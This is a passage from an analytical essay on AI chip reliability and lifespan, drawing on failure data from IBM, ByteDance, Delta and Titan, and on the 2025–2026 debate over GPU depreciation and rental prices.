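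The longer repairs take, the more chips are out of service at any moment, and a count of running machines won't include them.

### IBM's crashing servers

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that on average about 2% of the servers in a cluster called Vela crashed each month over two years, and in the worst case 5% did. Later papers tend to turn the average and the worst case into a range, which led to the broader claim that 2–5% of hardware fails each month.

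A crash rate of 2% a month is 24 crashes a year for every 100 servers. Each of Vela's servers holds eight GPUs, so the annual GPU loss would be 3% if every crash had destroyed exactly one GPU and 24% if every crash had destroyed all eight.

Neither is likely. The main cause of crashes was the baseboard, the circuit board that carries the eight GPUs. A less common cause was the network that connects the GPUs within a server. In both cases IBM removed the GPU system from the cluster until somebody, usually the vendor, had fixed or replaced it. Faults in the server's own memory modules also caused crashes, but IBM's staff could replace those modules fairly quickly.

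The crash rate also misses some GPU failures. IBM counted faults that did not bring down the server separately, including dead GPUs, corrupted HBM and bad power feeds. The 3% is therefore not a firm upper limit, even if each crash destroyed only one GPU. But the most frequent problem overall was a slow connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, which a reset fixed at least 95% of the time.

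Failures that don't cause a crash include memory corruption that makes results wrong while the program keeps running, much like silent data corruption. IBM's quicker health checks could not detect it. A deeper test could, but it needed exclusive use of the GPU, so the operators ran it only on idle servers.

Vela's operators kept about 10% of their servers in reserve to replace any that failed. For Delta, Cui and colleagues estimated that a month-long job on all 608 H100s would need 31 more GPUs, about 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. An estimate of a country's chips based on the size of its largest training jobs would leave out reserves like these.

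IBM's data are most useful for estimating losses in countries that cannot get repairs from the vendor, because the vendor repaired Vela's hardware in most of the worst cases. IBM does not break the crashes down by cause, but if we assume that half of the 24 annual crashes per 100 servers were baseboard failures, and that each would have permanently disabled eight GPUs without the vendor, the loss would be 12% of GPUs a year, more than the figure from Llama 3. If local engineers could save seven of the eight GPUs, the loss would be 1.5%.

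### Tickets and restarts at ByteDance

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and Nankai University analyzed maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*). Hardware faults made up 41% of the tickets, software faults 46%, and problems with the building or its surroundings, such as cooling and power, 13%. These shares don't give an annual failure rate without the total number of tickets and the period they cover. Counting every ticket as a hardware failure would overstate hardware failures by a factor of 2.4, and would overstate permanent failures by more if some of the hardware faults were temporary.

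Whether a GPU is recorded as faulty can depend on its owner's rules. For example, one type of fault that Sun and colleagues studied in detail is a GPU exceeding ByteDance's limit on uncorrected memory errors. A company with a higher limit would have kept the same GPU running without opening a ticket.

Sun and colleagues then trained software to predict four types of fault. For the faults it caught, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type. With that much notice, an operator can move the work to other GPUs before the fault interrupts a job. If such tools spread, interruptions per GPU could fall without any change in how long the chips last.

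Restarting the program on the same machines fixes some failures. Kim, Kim and Kim, who designed Leto to make those restarts faster, call these failures hardware-operable. The program has crashed or hung, but training can continue on the same servers and GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. They cite data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU system, where restarting the program resolved 73%.

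Applying those shares to the 220 interruptions in the Llama 3 run would lower the ceiling from 9% to about 7% or about 2.5%, depending on the study. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies measured training failures in general, while Meta had already attributed the 220 interruptions to a GPU or its memory.

Kim and colleagues call the other class "fatal failures", but it includes any failure that needs a reset, a repair or a replacement. A GPU that recovers after a two-minute reboot is counted with one that has burned out, so the number of fatal failures is not a count of dead chips. Almost all of Delta's errors in the GPU's system processor would count as fatal, yet the great majority of those GPUs returned to service.

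Kim and colleagues expect faults that leave the hardware usable to become more common. Clusters are growing, each GPU has more memory in which errors can occur, and newer GPUs are better at confining an error to one program. So interruptions could rise for years while the share of chips that fail permanently stays the same or falls.

### Other clusters and other chips

These rates are a doubtful guide to another country's stock, since they differ widely even between similar clusters in the United States. In *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared Delta with two other American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. The three systems have 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation, and the logs cover 67.8 million GPU-hours, or about 7,700 GPU-years. The rate of double-bit errors in Polaris was more than 2,500 times Delta's and about eight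 times Perlmutter's. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and temperature, power use or how busy the GPUs were.

Much of the difference comes from bursts of errors. Polaris recorded 39,144 double-bit errors on a single day in October 2023. The systems are much more alike in the share of GPUs affected. In each system, fewer than 0.53% of GPUs had any double-bit error over logged periods of 259 to 388 days. If the operators had discarded every GPU with such an error, they would have lost under about 0.75% of their GPUs a year from this cause. Other causes would add to that loss, such as the startup failures that put four of Delta's A100s out of use for good.

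None of these clusters is known to use Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. Blackwell may not behave like its predecessors, since uncorrectable memory errors tripled from the A100 to the H100 while faults elsewhere on the chip nearly vanished. A B200 has about twice as much memory as Delta's H100s. If the error rate per gigabyte stayed the same, about 20% of B200s would have an uncorrectable memory error each year, compared with 9.9% of those H100s. The number that owners would replace depends on how well the recovery features work, and Nvidia may have improved both the memory and the spares.

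For China, the more pressing gap concerns Huawei's Ascend chips, which supply most of the country's new AI computing power. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Huawei researchers, describes how the company's cloud service responds when an Ascend chip fails while running a language model. Huawei's software sorts faults into six levels, from the first, which needs no action, to the sixth, at which the system isolates the chip completely. The recovery method lets the model keep running without the failed chip, which may never rejoin the cluster.

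An isolated chip is out of service, but Li and colleagues say explicitly that it is still physically in the machine, and it may be repairable. To show that failures are common, the paper's introduction cites the 7.9-hour figure for 1,024 GPUs and IBM's figure of 2–5% of servers a month, but both come from clusters of Nvidia GPUs, not Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's chips use different processors, packaging and memory from Nvidia's, so their rate of permanent loss could be higher or lower.

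For GPUs in their first few years and with vendor support, the direct evidence favours a permanent loss rate well below 9% a year. If Delta's replacement rates are used as constant hazards, a country would still have 97% to 99% of its chips four years after a supply cut-off, compared with 70% at a hazard of 0.09. Even at 3% a year, the top of the range for Delta's H100s, 89% would remain. These estimates assume that old chips fail no faster than young ones and that vendor support continues, but a country under embargo could not count on that support.

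| Study | Chips | Duration | What was counted | Annual rate | What it implies for permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Interruptions blamed on a GPU or its memory | 9% per GPU (11% with smaller GPU categories) | A ceiling for the faults recorded; the true loss is probably much lower |
| Cui and colleagues, Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | Critical errors; replacements | 1,349% for errors; 0.4% for replacements | About 0.4%, with a range of 0.1% to 0.9% |
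| Cui and colleagues, Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | Critical errors; replacements | 749% for errors; 0.8% for replacements | About 0.8%, with a range of 0.1% to 3% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, Meta research clusters | A100s in two clusters | 11 months | Failures that stop a 1,024-GPU job | 108% per GPU | Almost nothing, as most of these failures cannot be dead chips |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Servers with eight GPUs each | 2 years | Server crashes | 24% per server | 3% if each crash kills one GPU; depends on repair |
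| Sun and colleagues, ByteDance | More than 1,000 GPUs | Not stated | Maintenance tickets, 41% of them for hardware | None | No rate, but most tickets are not hardware faults |
| Kim and colleagues, citing two studies | 19 ByteDance jobs; a 256-GPU system | Not stated | Failures resolved by a restart on the same hardware | None; 22.7% and 73% of failures | These failures cost no chips; the rest include resets as well as dead chips |
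| Zhu and colleagues, three supercomputers | 10,693 GPUs, mostly A100s | 259 to 388 days | GPUs with a double-bit memory error | Under about 0.75% | A ceiling for this one cause |

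## Do AI chips wear out with age?

Cui and colleagues followed Delta's GPUs for at most two and a half years, so the low replacement rates they found are for young hardware and may not hold in year six. Reliability engineers draw the failure rate of most machines against age as a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects that soon make them fail. It then stays low for years, when only accidents and random faults cause failures, and climbs again as parts wear out.

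### How a chip ages

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace permanent faults in GPUs to defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that give way early in service, and ageing. Ageing inside the silicon takes three main forms, and the package around it adds a fourth:

- Transistor ageing: voltage and heat trap electric charge in a transistor's insulating layer, so the transistor switches more slowly.
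- Insulator breakdown: the same very thin layer collects defects under voltage until current leaks through it.
- Electromigration: the current in a narrow wire pushes metal atoms along until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour.
- Solder and packaging fatigue: silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts when they warm up, and repeated heating and cooling cracks the joints between them.

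Steady heat speeds up ageing inside the silicon, while fatigue depends on how often the temperature swings. A GPU that runs at full load all year stays hot but goes through fewer swings than one that alternates between jobs and idleness. Constant heavy use can therefore speed up ageing in the silicon while limiting fatigue.

An ageing chip may not fail all at once. According to Tyagi and colleagues, circuits that have slowed may give wrong results only at particular voltages or clock speeds. An owner who notices might keep such a chip running at a lower speed. It would then remain in the surviving stock, but its H100-equivalent rating would slightly overstate its performance. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, write that permanent faults are becoming more common as circuits shrink. Their experiments simulate how such faults affect model training, so they don't measure how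 fast real chips age.

### What happened to Titan's GPUs

The best public record of how GPUs age comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from late 2012 until August 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each server. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation, about six times as many as the study of Meta's research clusters. The data span nearly all of Titan's working life, but the K20X is several generations older than the H100, so the results may not apply to newer chips.

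Titan looked very reliable in its first two years. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* (Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues) reports about one double-bit memory error a week between June 2013 and February 2015. The paper found no early peak in these errors and attributes this partly to acceptance tests, which had weeded out bad cards before Titan went into service. Delta's early peak also came during testing.

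Failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that double-bit errors caused 47 job failures in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, three and a half years after entering service, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day. By late 2016 the engineers had found a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU, but the GPU chip itself was sound.

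In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues identify the faulty part as a resistor of the wrong type. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit, and the only fix was to replace the GPU module. This was the third time Oak Ridge had to have Titan's GPUs reworked. The first two rounds dealt with their mechanical assembly.

Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by then, so Oak Ridge could not replace every card. It had replaced 9,500 of them by July 2017, choosing the ones that an Nvidia model rated most likely to fail from their age, position and exposure to heat. Zimmer and colleagues give round figures for the failures that followed. Converted to the same unit, Titan's record looks like this:

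| Period | Cards | What happened | Events per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to February 2015 | All 18,688 | About one double-bit error a week | 0.3 |
| Peak in 2016 | All 18,688 | 12 servers lost a day | 23 |
| After the replacements | 9,500 newer cards | One failure a day | 4 |
| After the replacements | 9,188 older cards | Five failures a day | 20 |

The rows count slightly different events, but the differences between their rates are too large for that to matter much. If the early 2015 rate had stayed constant, 98% of Titan's cards would have been expected to last six years. Instead, Oak Ridge replaced half of them within five. Delta's recorded rate is under 1% a year, but its record is only about as long as Titan's was when Titan's failures began to rise.

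A country without access to new cards would have had to keep using the old ones. If every failure among Titan's 9,188 older cards had meant a lost card, 45% of them would have remained after four years, compared with the 97% to 99% that Delta's rates imply. Some of those failures were probably errors that the card survived, so 45% is too low. But Nvidia's model had already identified the worst cards, and without replacements those would have stayed in the stock and failed too.

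Titan also shows that losses can affect a whole generation of chips at once. At Oak Ridge, every card of one model had the same bad component. The statistical range around Delta's replacement rate covers only chance variation in a small sample of independent failures, so it doesn't account for a shared defect like that.

### Corrosion, heat and use

The shape of the failure curve indicates that this was wear-out. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, fitted Weibull curves to the cards that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. They distinguish double-bit memory errors from "off-the-bus" failures, in which the server's CPU loses its connection to the GPU. The lost connections cluster at around three and a half years, as does the larger of two groups of memory errors. The fitted parameters correspond to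 a Weibull k of about 5 for the lost connections and about 7 for that group of memory errors, so the hazard rises far more steeply than at the k = 3 used earlier for the stock of chips.

The cause was still one cheap part, a resistor, not ageing inside the silicon. Wang and colleagues add that an electric current was enough to make the resistor fail, even if the GPU wasn't in use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the 2020 study nevertheless reports a strong correlation between failures and usage. Both findings can be true if computing heated the cards and heat sped up the corrosion.

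There is good evidence that hotter GPUs fail sooner. In each of Titan's cabinets, cold air rose through three stacked "cages" of GPUs. Tiwari and colleagues measured the top cage at more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than the bottom one. Min and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage failed soonest, and that the cage had a stronger effect on lost connections than on memory errors. GPUs in the row of cabinets nearest a wall also tended to fail earlier than those beside open space, possibly because heat escaped less easily near the wall.

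Such differences matter for national counts because some of a country's data centres are cooled better than others. A survival curve from one operator's best building could overstate how long chips last elsewhere.

### Counting chips that left before they failed

Oak Ridge took many of Titan's GPUs out of service while they still worked. It removed thousands as a precaution, and the rest were still installed when it switched the machine off. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reports that even parts of Titan were not worth the cost of power and cooling to another institution, and that its components would be recycled. In estimates of national stocks, thousands of working GPUs would therefore count as retired and then scrapped.

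Statisticians call such chips "censored". The researcher knows that a censored chip lasted at least until a certain date and knows nothing about it afterwards. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each chip for as long as somebody was observing it:

*share surviving = product, over each time at which chips fail, of (1 − failures / chips still under observation)*

Suppose an operator installs 100 GPUs and four fail in the first year, so 96% survive. The operator then removes 46 working GPUs for other reasons, leaving 50 under observation. Five of those (10%) fail in the second year, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86%. Counting the 46 removed GPUs as failures would give 45%, and counting them all as two-year survivors would give 91%.

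The method works if the removed chips would have failed at the same rate as the ones that stayed. Titan's did not meet that condition, because Oak Ridge deliberately removed the cards most likely to fail. At the height of the problem, Nvidia's model was more than 90% accurate in predicting which GPUs would fail. A curve that treats those removals as ordinary censoring will overestimate survival. Drawing a separate curve for each position in the cabinet corrects some of the error, since position was one of Nvidia's criteria, but it doesn't account for individual cards' earlier errors.

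The most recent analysis, *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026), has the same limitation. It trains a neural network to predict when GPUs fail, using data that Min and colleagues cleaned in 2023. Of the 19,319 GPUs in the data, 1,127 first failed through a lost connection and 3,093 through a memory error. The other 15,099 had no recorded failure by the time observation of them ended. Titan had room for about 630 fewer GPUs than the data cover, which suggests that Oak Ridge replaced roughly 1% of Titan's GPUs each year before 2016.

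*SSH-Net*, which includes no GPUs beyond those already studied, treats the two kinds of failure as competing risks because once a GPU has lost its connection, nobody can observe when its first memory error would have occurred. Its predictions confirm the effect of the cages and indicate that lost connections were relatively most likely at about two and a half to three and a half years.

Together, the 4,220 first failures affected 22% of the GPUs, but a first failure does not necessarily mean the chip is dead. The public Titan dataset records errors and dead GPUs in separate fields. A cosmic ray can cause a double-bit error in a healthy GPU, so Oak Ridge normally waited for several errors before it pulled a card. A lost connection can result from how a server's parts fit together. During the resistor problem, though, double-bit errors and lost connections were both often signs that a card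 would soon need replacing.

The 22% also leaves out cards that Oak Ridge removed before they failed. It replaced 9,500 GPUs by mid-2017, more than twice the number of first failures in the data. If nearly all the replaced cards dated from before 2016, over half of them had no recorded failure of either kind. The share of cards that would have failed by year six could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

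### "Three years at most"

Titan's record conflicts with a widely repeated claim that a GPU under heavy load lasts three years at most. Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim through a Tom's Hardware article to a tweet by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor. The tweet quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who said of GPUs in constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most".

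Goedecke suspects that the quotation comes from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. He infers this from similar screenshots that Tech Fund posted around October 2024, some of which credited Tegus. If he is right, the architect had a reason to sound certain. The quotation gives no failure rate or number of GPUs, and "lifespan" could mean either the time until a GPU breaks or the time until Google would want to replace it. Later versions of the claim give most GPUs even less time, only one or two years.

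The architect's claim that chips last at most three years is hard to reconcile with the field data if it means that they fail by then. Delta's operators replaced only four of their 448 A100s in 895 days, so nearly all the others would have had to fail in the next 200 days for three years to be the maximum. However, Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and the architect was talking about constant heavy use.

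Goedecke also draws on the survival curves in the 2020 Titan study. In the bottom cage, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the two best of the four positions within a slot, and more than 60% in the worst. His choice of the bottom cage favours his argument, because two-thirds of Titan's GPUs sat in warmer air. The resistor defect has the opposite effect, because a card without it should have done better. A third or more of the GPUs in some positions may have failed by year six, so the curves show that "three years at most" is wrong, but not that losses over six years are small.

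The reason GPUs lasted longer in some positions is less clear than Goedecke suggests. He agrees with Min and colleagues about which two positions were best, but he says they are nearest the cold air, whereas Min and colleagues place them higher up than the others. If Min and colleagues are right about the layout, rising warm air can't explain the difference.

### Old chips that are still running

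Goedecke cites two statements by cloud companies that suggest chips last longer. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at "100% utilization". In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that AWS had never retired a server with A100s.

Both companies benefit if old chips are seen as reliable, because they rent them out and because a longer accounting life lowers their yearly depreciation. Their statements may still be true. Goedecke argues that executives seldom lie outright about concrete technical facts, and both claims are concrete enough that employees could contradict them.

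Neither statement gives the share of chips that survived. Google's shows that some TPUs can work for eight years, but not how many of the original batch are left. "100% utilization" may only mean that customers keep every remaining TPU busy. The AWS statement is about retiring whole servers, so a server that has had several of its eight GPUs replaced would still count as never retired. Goedecke himself says AWS might have a reserve of unused A100s to swap in. The A100 came out in 2020, so even the oldest were at most about six years old when the AWS chief spoke.

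Other evidence is weaker. Goedecke cites an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News whose university cluster had lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year if the failure rate was constant. The commenter's claim is no easier to check than the architect's. Goedecke also found no sign that Oak Ridge bought a second set of GPUs for Summit, Titan's successor, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. This is a reason to doubt that they all failed after three years, but it gives little indication of how many did.

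The H100 may age differently from these older chips. It draws up to 700 watts, about three times as much as Titan's K20X, and its memory is stacked in the same package as the processor, whereas the K20X had separate memory chips on its board. More heat and a more complicated package could make the H100 age faster, although better cooling and error recovery could offset that.

The first H100s shipped in late 2022, so no chip of that power class can have a six-year record before late 2028. Most H100s are younger than Titan's cards were when their failures peaked, and Blackwell GPUs are younger still. For the chips that now make up most of the world's AI computing power, the hazard rate after about the fourth year is still an untested assumption.

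## Do GPUs last three years or six?

The best-known dispute about how long AI chips last is among investors and accountants, who disagree about how many years a company should take to charge the cost of its chips against its profits. In that debate, "three years" and "six years" usually mean an accounting life, sometimes an economic life, and rarely the age at which a chip fails. Anyone who puts one of these numbers into a survival function is therefore probably modelling the wrong event.

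### How depreciation works

Big cloud companies use straight-line depreciation for servers, which spreads the cost equally over the servers' assumed life. If a company buys $10 billion of AI servers, it charges $3.33 billion a year over three years or $1.67 billion a year over six. The total is the same, but compared with the three-year schedule, the six-year schedule raises reported profit before tax by $1.67 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

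A company's managers choose the useful life of its GPUs, subject to its auditors' approval. According to *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025), American accounting rules define useful life as the period over which managers expect equipment to benefit their own company. Two companies that buy the same servers but plan to use them differently can therefore assign them different useful lives within the rules.

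When managers change their estimate of how long servers will be useful, the change affects only future accounts. Suppose the company above has used a six-year life for two years and has $6.67 billion left to charge. If it now cuts the total life to four years, it charges $3.33 billion in each of the remaining two years and leaves earlier profits unchanged. A better estimate later on doesn't prove fraud because, as Usvyatsky explains, an old estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

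The assumed life affects profits most when spending is growing. A company that buys $10 billion of servers every year eventually records $10 billion a year in depreciation under either schedule, as three overlapping charges of $3.33 billion or six of $1.67 billion. If spending grows by 50% a year, annual depreciation is about 58% of current spending with a three-year life and about 37% with a six-year life. Rapid growth therefore makes the assumed life very important to investors, although it made the same assumption nearly irrelevant to estimates of the chip stock before a supply cut-off.

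### The lives that companies use

The table shows the lives that six large buyers assign to their servers in their filings.

| Company | Life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | From 4 years in January 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | From 4 years in July 2022 |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | From 4 to 5 in 2022; to 6 in 2024; back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | From 5 years in January 2025 |
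| Oracle | 6 years | From 5 years in its 2025 financial year |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 years in January 2023 |

CoreWeave rents out AI chips for a living, and its rivals use shorter lives. SiliconANGLE gives five years for Lambda and four for Nebius.

Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions in the same month. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter estimate to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation in 2025 at $1.4 billion. A year earlier, Amazon had lengthened its estimate, which saved $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta's longer estimate reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Both companies run large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, so physical durability can't explain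 why their estimates differ.

Most of the longer lives date from before the companies owned many GPUs. Usvyatsky points out that the companies set a single life for servers and networking equipment when ordinary processors (CPUs) filled many of their data centres. They kept using it as GPU servers became a larger share of their equipment. She expects companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon in shortening them for GPUs.

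That had not happened at Amazon's scale in the 2026 disclosures. Hudson Labs' table, which includes figures up to the first quarter of 2026, lists no further change at Amazon, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated the range of five to six years in his 2026 letter to shareholders. In October, Microsoft announced a longer life for its buildings, which are a separate item from the servers inside. The Russian news site ServerNews, in *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, reports that the company raised the expected life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25.

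Companies also disclose early retirements, which show that they gave up some machines before the end of their assumed life. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024 for servers and network equipment that it retired early. No early retirement of servers stands out among the one-off charges it itemises for 2025, which are for legal settlements, tax disputes, severance and impairments. Physical stores account for most of the impairments in the final quarter.

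### Burry's case and Nvidia's reply

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, brought the subject to wide attention in November 2025. He argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of GPUs every 12 to 18 months, and that each one reduces what the previous generation can earn. He puts a GPU's economic life at two to three years. If he is right, cloud companies that depreciate GPUs over five or six years record too little depreciation now, which overstates their current profits at the expense of later ones. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

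Nvidia replied later that month in a memo to financial analysts. According to The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), Nvidia argued that its customers consistently depreciate GPUs over four to six years, based on how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them. Nvidia sells the chips, so it benefits if people believe they last a long time. Its reply is also partly circular, because Burry's complaint is that customers' depreciation schedules are too long. Customers' records of how they use old GPUs would be stronger evidence than those schedules.

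Burry's three-year total of $176 billion depends on how much companies spend as well as on how long their chips last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the capital spending of the four largest buyers at roughly $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and a planned $670 billion in 2026. If half of that went on AI servers, bought evenly through each year, depreciating them over three years instead of six would add about $79 billion to depreciation in 2026 alone. That is nearly half of Burry's total, so if he is right about the lifetime, his total is probably too low.

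Companies' reported depreciation is rising quickly. Hudson Labs gives a figure of $7.3 billion for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in the first quarter of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier.

None of this requires chips to stop working. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, notes that Burry's argument leaves room for older GPUs to keep some commercial value. Burry's favourite historical comparison is with the companies that leased out IBM mainframes in the late 1960s. They depreciated the machines over eight years, while IBM used four. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, the leasing companies were right that the machines would keep running, but rents collapsed when IBM launched its next generation. By 1970 the companies' shares had fallen by about 80%, a crash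 that a count of working mainframes would not have shown.

### What an old GPU earns

An owner with power and space to spare should keep running a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The purchase price doesn't matter at that point, because switching the chip off will not bring the money back. Rental prices are the best public evidence of what a chip can earn. Zeoli collected these for the H100:

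| Date | Rent per GPU-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8.00 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

Spot prices, for capacity rented at short notice, usually can't be compared directly with contract prices, but contract prices alone rose by 38% in five months. Burry published his argument in November 2025, shortly after H100 rents had been at their lowest. Rents have risen since then, which counts against his argument.

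Zeoli puts the cash cost of running a GPU at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data centre space. The rent on a $2.75 H100 would have to fall by about 85% before its owner saved money by switching it off. Even the A100, released in 2020, rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, about two and a half to four times its running cost. AWS charged $4.10 for it at launch, so the rent has fallen by about 18% a year. If it kept falling at that rate from $1.02, it would reach $0.40 in nearly five years, when the oldest A100s would be about eleven years old. That is only an extrapolation, but CoreWeave has signed an A100 contract that runs to 2029.

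A literal economic life of two to three years doesn't fit these prices, but a chip's market price can fall long before the chip stops earning more than it costs to run. In Zeoli's example, an H100 is bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. It would then earn about $12,000 a year at a rent of $2.35 an hour. The chip pays for itself during the second year, and half of its six-year earnings come in the first two years.

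On this evidence, Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to straight-line depreciation, which charges $6,667 a year for the H100. That is about a fifth of the cash the chip earns in its first year and more than half of what it earns in its sixth. A method that charges more in the early years would match the cash better, and American accounting rules allow one. The choice of method doesn't affect chip counts, because both assume the same six-year life.

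Other analysts still defended a life of about three years in 2026. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who calculates that an H100 makes $36,000 of profit in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Unlike Zeoli, Brightman includes the cost of buying the chip, spread over its life, and the cost of the money tied up in it. A chip can therefore lose money by his measure even when its owner does better running it than switching it off. Brightman agrees that the hardware can physically run much longer.

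Brightman's estimate for the fourth year also looks pessimistic compared with recent rents. He gives the loss as a return of minus 34%. If that percentage is relative to the year's costs, those costs are about $13,000 and revenue is about $8,500, or just under $1 for every hour of the year. H100s rented for more than twice that in 2026, though no owner rents out a GPU every hour.

The more optimistic estimates of 2026 are also incomplete. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* relays a calculation by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter, against $21 billion of depreciation. His figures leave out the cost of borrowing, and he warns that the margin is narrow. Shanghai Metals Market's *AWS CFO* reports that AWS's finance chief, John Felton, said the company's AI servers pay for themselves in under three years. That payback period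 doesn't show how long a server keeps earning afterwards.

### Why old chips became more valuable

Both sides agree that rents rose in 2026 but disagree about why. Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, told Yahoo Finance that older GPUs were holding their value better than expected. Nvidia's finance chief at the time said in August that its computing products were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Burry attributes the higher rents to shortages of memory and power, and expects rents to drop once those shortages ease and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, arrives in volume.

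In September 2026 Nvidia showed investors a chart in which its GPUs kept more of their value than a five-year accelerated depreciation schedule implies. Burry objects that the values come from a Silicon Data model of future rents over an assumed eight-year life, not from sales of used chips. He has a point, because a model that assumes chips last eight years can't be evidence that they do.

The evidence from resale prices is also mixed. Blockworks reports that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value, whereas The National Law Review cites a December 2025 newspaper report of H100s selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. The gap may be partly due to demand recovering between the two reports, and partly to comparing modelled values with sale prices.

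A GPU glut is a real possibility. Ken Griffin, who founded the investment firm Citadel, warned in October 2026 that rents could go into "freefall" if companies install more GPUs than customers need. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* reports little evidence of a glut so far, because H100 rents had risen 45% since December. In a glut, many GPUs could stand idle, and some owners could go bankrupt, in which case their chips would pass to creditors and new owners.

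Newer GPUs do more work per watt, so an owner who cannot get more electricity may have to remove old chips to make room for them. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what the new chips cost. Suppose that, for each kilowatt, a data centre's old chips earn $4,000 a year after running costs and new ones would earn $12,000. If the new chips cost $6,000 a year to own, they leave $6,000, which is more than the old chips earn. If they cost $9,000, they leave only $3,000, and the owner does better to keep the old chips. A big improvement in output per watt therefore doesn't by itself end the economic life of the previous generation.

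A shortage of power also slows the installation of new chips across the market, which makes chips already installed more valuable. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya gives this as the reason for the high H100 rents. An H100 could therefore be uneconomic in a Virginia data centre that is short of power and profitable in one elsewhere with power to spare. Judging by the rents, the market-wide shortage of installed chips seems to have mattered more in 2026.

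### From frontier training to lighter work

Old chips usually stop being used to train the largest models before they stop being used for other work. Epoch AI has measured how long each design is used for this training, from the chip's release to the publication of the last "frontier" model known to have used it. It defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the five designs in the analysis from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven older designs, the median is 2.6 years.

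Epoch AI's median lifespan may be too short because it leaves out two of the 14 designs, which had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months and might be used again. However, each lifespan is slightly too long because publication usually comes weeks or months after training ends. Epoch AI also could not identify the chips used to train some frontier models.

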